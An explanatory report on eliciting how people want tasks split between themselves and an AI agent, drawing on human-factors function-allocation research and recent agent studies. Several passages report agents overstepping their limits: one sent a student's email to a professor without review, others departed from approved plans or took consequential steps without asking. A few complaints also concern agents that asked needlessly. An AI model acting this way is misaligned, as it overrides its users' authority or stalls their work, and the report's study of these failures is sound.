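# Eliciting how people want work divided between themselves and an AI agent

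## What it means to divide work with an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a person by using software tools. It can open files, search the web, run code, fill in forms and send messages. Giving it a task is called delegation. An allocation is a division of the task between the person and the agent, including which parts each does and who approves the result. Elicitation is finding out what the person wants, whether by asking questions, offering choices or observing behaviour.

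*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a program that performs tasks on someone's behalf "by designing its workflow and utilizing available software tools". Because an agent works out its own steps, a person who delegates to one hands over some say in the method along with the labour. A spreadsheet macro also does work for its owner, but it follows steps the owner wrote.

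Agents now carry out long, multi-step jobs from a short instruction in plain language. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes handing over such jobs as increasingly common. So for much of the work people do at a computer, an agent's inability to do a task is no longer the usual reason to keep it.

### One month-end, four things to divide

In a hypothetical example, an accountant closes a client company's books every month with the help of an agent. She reconciles the accounts by matching every entry on the bank statement to an entry in the company's ledger and explaining any that don't match. She queries odd expenses, such as a hotel bill for two rooms when one person travelled. She writes to the client with the month's figures and the open questions. Then she signs off, which tells anyone who relies on the books that they are right and that she is responsible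 for them.

How much of this should the agent do? Suppose she says "most of it". Nobody could configure the agent from that answer.

She might mean the labour of matching entries, but matching also requires decisions, such as whether a difference of two pounds counts as a match and how long an unexplained item may sit there before someone writes it off. She can let the agent make these decisions as it goes, or she can give it her firm's rules and insist on them. Delegating the work is therefore separate from delegating the choice of method, and people notice when an agent chooses the method without permission. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work, leaving out complaints that an agent simply lacked the ability. Of the 6,623 failures they found, 11.5% were departures from the expected course of the work. The researchers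 paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The percentage doesn't measure how common the problem is, because people post about what annoys them. When the same team surveyed 73 experienced users, the ranking of failures on Reddit was unrelated to how many of those users had met each one.

The accountant might hand over both the matching and the rules for matching, but still want to approve every reconciliation before it enters the accounts. A survey respondent quoted in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a set of papers on how agents should handle risk for their users, argues that developers may be tempted to avoid liability by making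 users accept or reject a plan at the last second. Accepting a plan this way is an endorsement only if the person can see what the agent is doing and why, and has the attention to take it in.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation moves authority and responsibility as well as tasks. Measuring only the quantity of work delegated can therefore mislead badly. For an accountant, signing off the books takes hardly any labour and is almost entirely a matter of responsibility. An agent could tick the box in a second, but the client would still want to know which person is responsible for the figures. A measure based on hours would show almost no change if the accountant gave sign-off to the agent.

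She can also keep or lose the power to change the division later. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine five ways to build an agent with the same model, tools and request, each leaving the user a different role. A "collaborator" can take over the agent's work at any moment. A "consultant" can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take control directly. The agent could do the same share of the reconciliations in both designs. If the matching went wrong halfway through, a collaborator could take over the ledger and finish the job, while a consultant without direct control would have to ask the agent to fix it.

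Two people can want an agent to do the same share of the work but under very different arrangements. For example, two accountants might each want the agent to do 80 percent of the hours. One dictates the matching rules, never looks at the output, and can cancel the arrangement at any time. The other lets the agent choose its own rules, reads every page of the output, and can't step in once a job is running.

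Wheeler and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey that execution, collaboration, leadership and authority "need not move together". The four are only partly separate, however. Respondents who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want it to do more of the task, whereas the wish to stay involved had no independent association with how much they wanted to automate. A single scale from fully manual to fully automatic, of the kind that automation researchers have long used, can therefore summarize an arrangement fairly well, but it is a poor way to specify one.

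### Three answers to what a person wants

Even with the four things separated, "what the accountant wants" could mean any of three divisions. Her *stated allocation* is the division she says she wants, in a survey, an interview or an instruction. Her *revealed allocation* is the division her behaviour shows, in an experiment or in her use of a product. Her *reflective allocation* is the division she would endorse if she had thought it over and had correct beliefs about the agent.

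These distinctions predate AI agents. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008), which discusses pensions, separates the tastes that would make sense of what a person did from the preferences that represent the person's actual interests. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a work of philosophy, describes options for aligning an AI that include following a person's instructions, following the preferences their behaviour reveals, and doing what the person would want "if I were rational and informed". The reflective allocation applies that last idea to the division of work.

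In the accountant's letters to her client, the division of work she asks for, the one she practices, and the one she would choose if she were informed can all differ. When she sets up the agent, she tells it to draft each letter and wait for her approval. By the third month she approves every draft within a few seconds, too fast to have read it, so in practice the agent writes and sends the letters. Suppose the agent's routine letters are faultless, but its letters questioning an expense occasionally name the wrong employee, and she knows neither fact. If someone told her both and gave her an evening to think, she would let the agent send the routine letters without her and write the letters that question an expense herself. That division gives the agent more freedom with the routine letters than she asked for, and less with the others than either her instructions or her approvals gave it,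 so no compromise between what she says and what she does would produce it.

Nobody in this story has lied. Beshears and colleagues use a small model that shows how a sincere plan and the later behaviour can part company. Say that reading a draft properly costs the accountant 4 units of effort and saves her 6 units of trouble a month later, and that she gives anything in the future half the weight she gives the present. When she plans ahead, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so she halves both:

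−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = 1

Reading the drafts looks worthwhile, and she says that she will. When the draft is on her screen, the effort is due now and only the benefit is still to come:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

She clicks, and next month she will make the same resolution and break it again. The original example is about an investment, but the same arithmetic applies to any chore whose reward comes later, including checking an agent's work.

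In the experiment behind *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively through their choices than through written instructions, partly because they had trouble putting the preferences into words. Many did not recognise which approach served them better and delegated to the less accurate agent. But choices need interpreting too. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* explains that many different goals can make the same observed behaviour optimal. An accountant who approves the agent's letters within seconds may trust the agent, have too much work, or use software that will not release a letter without a click. Only in the first case has she shown that she wants the agent to send letters by itself.

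Something close to the letter case has happened with real users. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. For one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for each of the other four tasks, which included finding a file and planning a schedule. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still said "there should exist a guardrail" to hold the email back until a person had reviewed it.

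Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The user regrets that the agent took an action they would not have authorised, even though they have no complaint about the quality of the work. The student's instruction was a stated allocation, and the student no longer agreed with it before the session was over. The study had only twenty students, all new to agents, and the email differed from the other tasks in several ways at once. It was irreversible, it reached another person, and that person was a professor. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences caused the regret. Still, the case shows that an agent can follow an instruction exactly and divide the work in a way the person does not endorse.

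Nobody can observe the reflective allocation. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a similar concept, "deep" preferences, which are those that would best satisfy a person's deep values, and sets them aside as the hardest kind to elicit. One way around this is to ask the person later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a measure of this sort, called reflective endorsement, in which dissatisfaction is high if the person, looking back, would prefer some readily available revision of what happened.

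Hindsight of this kind is at least measurable, but the verdict depends on when the person is asked and how the arrangement has changed them by then. After two years without reconciling anything, the accountant might warmly endorse an agent that does all the reconciling, because she could no longer do it herself. People adapt their wants to their circumstances, so later regret and approval are good evidence about the reflective allocation but are not the same as it.

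### Who decides when nobody asks

This matters in practice because work gets divided whether or not anyone consults the accountant. If nobody asks her, the division depends on the product's default, her employer, or whatever the technology can't do.

A default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing, and the company can change it without any action from her. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of the company's coding agent on its Pro, Max and Team plans began in "auto mode" from 14 August. In that mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. An accountant who used one of those apps and never opened the settings would have stopped approving individual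 actions when the default changed.

She could choose a different setting, but the pension evidence in Beshears and colleagues suggests that many people keep the default. At four American companies that made new staff opt in to a retirement plan, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after joining, even though three of the four offered a large employer contribution to those who did. After the companies switched to automatic enrolment, while letting staff opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. Some people put off the decision, and some treat the default as considered advice. Approval prompts interrupt users far more often than pension forms do, so the effect may well be smaller for agents, but it is unlikely to disappear.

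Employers also decide how work is divided, and often have better standing to do so, since they pay for the hours and answer to the client. Anthropic promises to email administrators before auto mode becomes the default in a large organisation. Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes how the healthcare technology company Garner Health gave the coding agent to all 550 of its employees and encourages them to spend about two hours a week automating the most repeatable parts of their jobs. The story is marketing material, but the policy it describes is ordinary. Reconciling accounts is highly repeatable work. Our accountant may find it tedious, or it may help her notice when a client's spending becomes unusual. Her employer might overrule her in either case, and might be right to, but it needs to know her preference to take it into account.

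The limits of the technology used to determine much of how work was divided, because people had to do whatever the machine could not. As agents become able to do more, somebody has to choose more of the division. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, so developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

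Asking also has drawbacks, which are the best argument for relying on a sensible default instead. Of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, 276 were about agents that took consequential steps without asking, and 81 were about agents that asked when they should have proceeded. Pochampally and colleagues favour permissions that vary by type of action. For example, an agent might search files freely but always check before sending an email. They concede that if the choices grow too complicated, people will fall back on settings that are far too loose or far too strict. The accountant's month-end has four jobs with four things to divide in each, so asking about all of them would take sixteen questions before the agent could start matching entries.

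## Theories of which functions to give to people and which to machines

Working out the answers from general principles would spare the accountant sixteen questions. Researchers in human factors, the discipline that fits equipment and procedures to the people who use them, have looked for such principles since the mid-twentieth century. The problem, which they call function allocation, is to decide which of a system's functions people should perform and which machines should. A function can be as large as navigating an aircraft or as small as matching two entries in a ledger.

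The best-known answer is the Fitts list, which comes from a 1951 report on the design of a future air traffic control system. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the report for the US National Research Council. He and his colleagues asked which functions "should be performed by human operators and which by machine elements" (quoted in *The ironies of human factors*, 2025). In eleven statements, they judged people better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at repetitive tasks, calculation, applying great force smoothly and doing many things at once.

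*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) points out that Fitts and his colleagues specified "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Many engineers still accepted the list without question. It was nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that it was still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

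### Three rules for one month-end

Read literally, the Fitts list means that each function should go to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) calls this comparison allocation, following a 1991 classification by the engineer William Rouse, and describes two alternatives. Under leftover allocation, designers automate every function they can, and people do the rest. Under economic allocation, a person keeps a function if automating it would cost more than paying the person to do it.

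To see whether the choice of rule matters to the accountant, suppose the agent matches bank entries faster and more accurately than she does and writes clearer letters. She is better at querying odd expenses because she knows the client's staff, though the agent can do it passably. Her time costs £60 an hour and the agent's costs next to nothing, but some of what the agent does makes work for her. Querying expenses takes her an hour, or £60. If the agent does it, she spends half an hour apologising for needless queries, which costs £30. Writing the letter takes her 15 minutes, or £15, because she has the month's figures in her head. Checking the agent's version takes her 20 minutes, or £20.

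| Task | Comparison | Leftover | Economic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Querying odd expenses | Accountant | Agent | Agent |
| Writing to the client | Agent | Agent | Accountant |
| Signing off | Accountant, while her judgment is better | Agent, unless the law or the firm requires a person | Agent, unless someone puts a price on the liability |

The rules give the same result only for the matching. Under economic allocation she writes to the client about expenses she has never looked at, and under leftover allocation she may have nothing to do.

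None of the rules handles sign-off well, because signing takes almost no skill or time. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), a review by Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, helps explain the difficulty. Designers commonly ask whether a machine can be given the authority to carry out a function, but forget to ask who will be responsible for the result. A person will be responsible unless the machine is safe in all foreseeable conditions. If the accountant must sign for reconciliations that she has no time or means to check, she is in what human factors researchers call a responsibility-authority double bind.

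Inagaki points out that a person's advantage over a machine at a task may not always hold, because operators tire and some functions become harder under time pressure. At takeoff, airline pilots usually control both the aircraft's lateral course and its vertical path. They may hand the vertical path to the automation during the climb, and often hand over both while cruising. If the division had to stay fixed for the whole flight, designers could choose from only four combinations, none of them practical. Inagaki concludes that designers need to decide who does what and when.

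### Ten levels and four stages

Comparison, leftover and economic allocation all hand over a function whole, but a person and a machine can also share one. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. In a later, simplified version that Inagaki reproduces, they run roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
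2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts automatically and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
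9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

An agent that asks for permission before each action is at level 5. The accountant's agent was at this level when it drafted each client letter and waited for her approval. It was still at level 5 when she began approving drafts unread, because the levels describe what the computer does. Feigh and Pritchett criticise such scales for this reason. Someone too busy to judge a system's suggestions can in effect be taking orders from it, even if suggestions are all it makes, while a person may constantly override a system near the top of the scale. If someone asks for level 5, a developer knows when the agent must stop, but not whether anyone will read what it shows them.

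Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme in 2000 by dividing work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and proposing that designers choose a level of automation for each. Inagaki illustrates this with the collision warning system in airliners. When it detects another aircraft on a dangerous course, it tells the pilots to "climb, climb, climb", which puts the deciding stage at level 4. The system cannot manoeuvre the aircraft itself, so the pilots do, and they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong.

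For the odd expenses, the accountant could let the agent collect every receipt and flag the unusual ones without asking. It could then suggest which to raise, but wait for her approval before sending any query. No single level describes that arrangement. The students who wanted OpenClaw to ask before emailing a professor seem to have had something similar in mind, since they regretted that the email was sent, not that it was drafted.

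Control over the last stage can be worth less than it seems, however, because automation at earlier stages limits what there is to decide. Inagaki gives the example of an engine that catches fire during takeoff. The sensors detect the fire, but the system delays the fire bell until the aircraft reaches a certain altitude, such as 400 feet, or until some time has passed, such as 25 seconds after the takeoff decision speed. Designers do this because giving operators every piece of information at once can do harm. Similarly, even if the accountant insists on approving every query, she can't approve one about a receipt that was filtered out by the agent sorting them.

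### What happens to the rest of the job

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the whole approach of dividing work by a list of strengths and weaknesses. They argue that automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines", so a designer cannot assume, as the list requires, that a machine can replace a person at one function and leave everything else as it was. When a designer exploits some strength of the computer, the people around it acquire new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, and the comparison that justified the decision no longer holds. Dekker and Woods would have developers stop asking who does what and instead ask of people and automation, "How do we make them get along together?"

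Under the economic rule, the accountant kept the letter because she could write it in 15 minutes. She could do that because she remembered the figures after hours of matching entries and querying expenses, but the same rule gives both of those tasks to the agent. She will now have to read up on the month before she can write the letter or check the agent's version, so the table's £15 and £20 are both out of date. The comparison rule has the same problem. If she was good at spotting odd expenses partly because she came across them while matching entries, she may lose her advantage over the agent soon after it takes over the matching.

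*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Eric Johnson's report to NASA, recounts studies from the 1980s in which cockpit automation reduced the manual work of flying but added mental work. In one survey of pilots who flew highly automated aircraft, more than half agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload. Pilots blamed the need to reprogram the flight computer, and the automation required more work during phases such as arrival and approach, when they were already busy. These are pilots' impressions of early equipment, not measurements, but they suggest that automation can add work as well as remove it.

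A 1994 crash at Nagoya, which Johnson also describes, supports the argument in a different way. On the approach, the first officer of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft abandon the landing and climb. He pushed the nose down to continue the approach, while the autopilot added thrust and trimmed the nose up. Control was clearly divided, with the first officer operating the elevators and the autopilot operating the thrust and the horizontal stabiliser. He felt the control column resist him but didn't know that the resistance came from an autopilot set to climb. An accurate list of who was doing what would not have shown that the two were working towards opposite ends.

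De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list by treating it as a scientific theory that explains the allocations designers have already made. They judge it by six criteria: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. They argue that the list captures the main regularity in automation, that machines are given the functions they perform better than people. They observe that designers in aviation, robotics and driving have generally automated the routine tasks and left diagnosis and planning to people. More elaborate methods take account of workload or context, but tend to work only for narrow cases. Theories of human-machine teamwork do not specify whether to automate a function, which also makes them difficult to refute.

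De Winter and Dodou also show that the 1951 authors were less naive than their critics suppose. In their report, the 1951 authors urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. They also warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill at manual control. Decades later, Lisanne Bainbridge made such problems famous as the "ironies of automation".

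This is convincing as history, but it concedes a lot to Dekker and Woods, because a theory can correctly describe what designers automate even if the designers are making a mistake. De Winter and Dodou accept that on their reading the list is not meant to guide engineering decisions, but the accountant needs guidance. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the attempt to make a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

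The defence is also weaker now than it was in 2011, when de Winter and Dodou wrote that people in highly automated systems were there to perceive patterns, reason inductively and improvise. An agent that works out its own steps from a plain-language request does some of each. A critic named Jordan anticipated this problem in 1963, arguing that the more comparable people are to machines, the more easily a machine can replace them. Once an agent is better than the accountant at every task it can do, comparison allocation gives the same result as leftover allocation, and both leave her only the tasks the agent can't do.

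### Designing for dependence on each other

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turn Dekker and Woods's vague question about getting along into a method for designing robots that work with people. They start from how the parties to a joint activity depend on each other, and argue that each should be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. The first officer at Nagoya had a clear share of the work but couldn't tell what the autopilot was set to do. For the accountant's reconciliations, the agent might mark the matches it is unsure of, say when it is about to write off an old item, and accept a correction without starting again.

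Designing for interdependence still involves allocation, because somebody has to decide who sends the letter, but it changes what a designer has to weigh. Feigh and Pritchett separate taskwork, which serves the goal directly, from the teamwork needed to coordinate it, and point out that every division of the same tasks creates its own teamwork. A designer who gives the matching to the agent also gives the accountant the job of answering the agent's questions about unmatched items. The half hour of apologies in the example is also work created by how the tasks were divided, and a designer who compared only how well each party handles expenses would miss it.

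### Whether the levels predict anything

Human factors researchers disagree about whether levels of automation have predictable effects. If they do, a designer can tell users what to expect from each level. In 2018 David Kaber reviewed the research and acknowledged that experiments on levels had produced conflicting results. He wanted finer-grained models, but would keep using the existing ones in the meantime because they are convenient and designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that, after 65 years of imprecise predictions, the concept itself was probably at fault.

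Much of the debate concerns a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which covered 18 experiments. As automation increased, people performed better in routine conditions and had less work to do, but they performed worse when the automation failed and had a poorer grasp of what was going on. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four show no consistent pattern. Among air traffic controllers, the degree of automation was unrelated to performance, workload or awareness of the situation. Airline pilots did better at the routine task with more automation, while military personnel working outside their expertise did worse. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, awareness improved as automation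 increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect implies.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), the meta-analysts Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues respond to a fuller account of the nuclear research. They point out that the failure in the experiment was a valve that didn't close. The software that guided the operators kept working, so it is not very surprising that more of it did no harm. The measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings, and they say that whether it applies to such settings is an open question.

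Their objections to the nuclear experiment are good, but levels of automation still have very little support from studies of skilled people doing their own jobs. The support comes mainly from laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Practitioners are divided too. Kaber cites the car industry's adoption of levels for driving automation as a sign that they are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that several airlines wrote strict levels into their policies and then dropped them, because pilots switch parts of the automation on and off in combinations that don't fit an ordered scale. They also describe a 2014 workshop on oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

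Sheridan, who helped invent the levels of automation, doubts that function allocation for system design can become a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as expecting the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". If he is right, the accountant's first choice of level should be provisional, because neither she nor the designer can be sure how it will turn out.

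### Where the worker's wishes come in

A designer could apply all of the theories described so far without knowing what workers want. De Winter and Dodou include job satisfaction, motivation and individual differences among the many things that the Fitts list leaves out. The 1951 report did recommend giving people active tasks, but its reasons were that activity keeps them alert and maintains their skills. Inagaki notes that leftover and economic allocation do not guarantee job satisfaction. For the four-stage model, Johnson reports that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed judging a design first by its effects on mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions.

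Feigh and Pritchett come closer to considering what people want. They set five requirements for dividing functions: each party must be capable of each function it receives, each must be capable of all its functions together, the coordination must be reasonable, the division must suit the way the work unfolds, and designers must choose it deliberately. They also discuss boredom and the incoherent jobs that result when people are given whatever functions the machines don't take. They want people to be free to choose strategies that suit the situation and their own abilities, and warn that people respond to an overly rigid division by working around the automation or not using it. Those responses presumably reflect what people want, but none of the five requirements obliges a designer to find that out.

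Some of the field does consider people's wishes. *To automate or not to automate*, an article on the human factors of automation, describes designing around users' "needs and wants" as a central part of the field's response to automation. Nectar's *User-Centred Requirements Handbook* lists both job satisfaction and efficiency as aims of task allocation, and some sociotechnical methods involve end users in design. Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources* includes people's desire to perform a function among the criteria that designers consider, although a consultancy's newsletter is weak evidence of what designers generally do.

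Job satisfaction also differs from what someone wants for a particular task. A designer can make a job more satisfying without consulting the person who does it, and the accountant could be content with her job and still want the matching back. When these methods do consult users, they mostly do so to design a system that many people will share. That was reasonable for a cockpit, since pilots have to train on common procedures and take over from one another, but an agent's settings can differ from one accountant to the next. The airlines that dropped their strict levels had already moved in this direction by letting each pilot choose the combination of automatic features that suited the situation.

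## Experiments in which operators set their own level of automation

A pilot who turns parts of the autopilot on and off during a flight is using adaptable automation, in which the person changes the level of automation during the work. In adaptive automation, the machine changes it. Human factors researchers have compared the two in simulated cockpits, control rooms and drone stations. When operators can set the level themselves, their choices show how they divide the work in practice, which is a revealed allocation. Because the simulated tasks have right answers, researchers can also measure performance, and they have found that people don't always do their best work at the level they choose.

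### How a machine decides when to switch

Adaptable automation needs only a control, such as a key that turns it on and off, but adaptive automation needs a rule for when to change. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) divide the design problem into how the system changes its behaviour and what triggers the change. Researchers have tried several triggers.

The simplest trigger is a critical event, such as a malfunction. The accountant's agent could take over the matching whenever a bank statement has more than 500 entries, or hand back to her any payment over £10,000. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* that such rules don't depend on how the operator is coping.

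Other triggers depend on the operator's performance. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, had students clear simulated aircraft for landing while keeping a gauge within its safe range on another screen. If a student's success with the gauge fell one standard deviation below their average in training, the researchers took this as a sign of overload and switched the aircraft task to automated assistance. They switched back when the student's success rose one standard deviation above that average. The students got no warning of the switches and didn't know that an experimenter was making them by hand. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, warns that a system that reacts to performance in real time may switch rapidly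 between modes, so operators lose track of which is on.

A person can be thinking hard without touching a control, so some systems measure the body instead. Bailey and colleagues attached electrodes to participants' scalps and calculated an engagement index from the power of the brain's electrical signal in three frequency bands:

engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta is the fastest of the three bands, and a higher index is supposed to mean that the person is more engaged. Every two seconds, the software recalculated the index from the previous 20 seconds and used it to switch one task between manual and automatic. The aim was to keep engagement steady by giving people more to do when it fell and less when it rose.

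Designers can also model how operators usually behave and have the automation step in where the model predicts trouble. Montgomery notes that this makes the switches more predictable but may be less useful in an emergency. Jessica Johnson's review of adaptive automation, *Teaming With Technology* (2025), describes some newer systems that switch only after detecting both a drop in performance and a sign of high workload.

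### The levels people choose

*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) provides the largest body of evidence on what operators choose, pooling five experiments with 154 participants. All five used a computer simulation of a complex workplace and offered up to six levels of automation. About 95% of the operators spent more than half the time at one level. They strongly preferred intermediate levels to those near either end of the scale. Most rarely switched levels, and when they did, they usually moved by a small step.

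The researchers also examined whether performance was related to the level people used or to frequent switching, but their summary of the results leaves this question open. Other experiments, described below, suggest that people can settle on a level that isn't the best for them.

When people can only turn automation on or off, they tend to do the work themselves. Bailey and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which operators overwhelmingly preferred manual control, and they observed the same preference in their own experiment. Participants could press a key to automate one of their tasks for ten seconds, as often as they liked. Some automated it for up to 40% of the session, but most did so for only about 7%, or roughly 19 key presses in 45 minutes. In a thesis, Lehman (2019) found that participants tended to keep control even when the automation was highly reliable, though they sometimes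 ran out of time as a result.

These results can be consistent with the preference for intermediate levels. Someone who wants suggestions but also the final say will appear to prefer manual control if the experiment only lets them turn automation on or off. If the accountant's software let her choose only between doing the reconciliations herself and never seeing them, she might well do them herself, and the developer would learn very little about the division she wanted.

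Even an option in the middle of the scale can be unpopular. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, asked students to pick out target lines on a screen and target tones in headphones, with a machine that was right 90% of the time. The students could choose among four levels:

1. They did everything themselves.
2. They answered first, then saw the machine's answer and could change their own.
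3. They used the second arrangement for the left side of the screen or the left earphone, and the fourth for the right.
4. The machine answered, and they had three seconds to veto it.

The 36 students spent hardly any time at the third level, which divided the work equally. Thropp and colleagues suggest that developing a strategy for it took too much effort. The students showed no statistically significant preference among the other three levels, though they used the veto more when they had to handle lines and tones at once (41% of the time, against 30%). The accountant may likewise prefer that she and the agent both look at every reconciliation, rather than each doing half.

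### The cost of having to choose

Bailey and colleagues measured how much attention it takes to choose a level of automation. Their participants used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a set of cross hairs. At the same time, they pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at 2,500 gallons and watched an automated system for failures. In one experiment, half of the 36 students whose results counted could press a key that automated the joystick task for ten seconds. The other students had no control over the automation. The researchers paired each of them with a student who had the key, and their joystick task became automatic at exactly the same moments as that student's.

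Both groups therefore got the same amount of help on the same schedule. The students with the key rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, against 60.5 for their partners, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, even though they could call for help when they needed it. They also did worse at managing the fuel, with an average error score of 183 against 128. Bailey and colleagues conclude that deciding when to call for help had become a fourth task for these students.

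The researchers then compared the students who had the key with those in an earlier experiment whose brain signals had controlled the switching. The brain-signal group rated their workload at 58.6, about one standard deviation lower than the group with the key. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly on any of the tasks.

The lower workload seems to have come mainly from not having to decide, rather than from the brain signals. Partners of the brain-signal group, who got the same switches regardless of their own brain signals, rated their workload at 63.3, not significantly different from the brain-signal group's 58.6. All three groups without a key were at around 60, and only the group that had to choose was above 70. The brain signals may have helped students whose attitudes made them prone to complacency about automation. Among these students, those in the brain-signal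 group had a better grasp of what the instruments showed than those who got someone else's schedule.

The key also gave students rather poor control. Each press took effect for only ten seconds, and they could not ask for longer, a limitation that Bailey and colleagues acknowledge. They report that students who pressed the key more often did worse at the joystick task, and they attribute this to the distraction of choosing. But students who were struggling with the joystick also had more reason to press the key.

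Montgomery's first experiment gives another reason to be careful when interpreting people's choices. Seventeen students controlled the water levels in two reservoirs, reset gauges that went too high, and clicked on a bar when it turned red. Either the students decided when to hand the gauges to the computer, or the computer took them over when performance fell. The students scored highest when they controlled the switching, averaging 1,714 points, compared with 1,367 under the lowest-scoring of the four machine-controlled methods.

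However, the students knew they earned points only for the gauges they reset themselves. When Montgomery recalculated the scores to include the computer's resets, the students who controlled the switching averaged 1,872, while the machine-controlled methods ranged from 1,777 to 1,944. Students also caught only 86% of the high gauges when they were in control, compared with 93% or 95% when the computer took over in response to their performance on all the tasks.

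So the students kept the gauges for themselves at least partly because they were rewarded for it. An accountant whose firm judges her by the hours she bills has a similar reason to keep doing the matching herself, however well the agent does it. An agent that learned only from her choices would mistake her firm's incentives for her preferences.

Control did have one clear benefit in Montgomery's experiment. When the students chose the mode themselves, they rarely tried to reset a gauge the computer was already handling. They made this mistake in 1.4% of display updates during automation, compared with about 6% when the computer could take over the gauges and 9% when it could also give them back.

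### When a fixed level does better

Thropp and colleagues make the most direct case that people may choose more control than is good for them. They first asked 303 students how much of a detection task they would want a computer to do if it was right 90% of the time. On average, students who scored low on a questionnaire about attentional control wanted the computer to do 67.5% of the task, and those who scored high wanted 61.5%. Among the students who then performed the task with a free choice of automation level, the low scorers again tended to choose more automation, but the difference was not significant.

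In a second experiment, 32 new students did the same task but could not choose their level of automation. The researchers assigned half to answer first, with the option to revise, and half to a level at which the machine answered and they could veto. Performance was measured by d′ ("d prime"), which captures how well someone tells targets from non-targets and is zero when they can't tell them apart. The students with the veto scored 2.27 and those who answered first scored 1.77, a difference of 0.9 standard deviations.

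Thropp and colleagues conclude that people did better with a fixed level than with a choice, and that the control operators want "does not necessarily reflect their actual needs". For tones, the average score was 2.84 with a fixed level and 2.16 with a choice. For lines, the averages were 1.37 and 1.14. These averages aren't fully comparable, because those for students with a choice include answers they gave without the machine's help, while those for the fixed levels count only final answers given with its help. The scores also come from two separate experiments, and the researchers did not test the difference between them statistically.

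A short calculation suggests what was going on. To find d′, researchers convert the rate of correct detections and the rate of false alarms into standard deviations, written z, and subtract one from the other. The machine detected 90% of the targets and raised a false alarm for 10% of the non-targets, so its own score was:

d′ = z(0.9) − z(0.1) = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56

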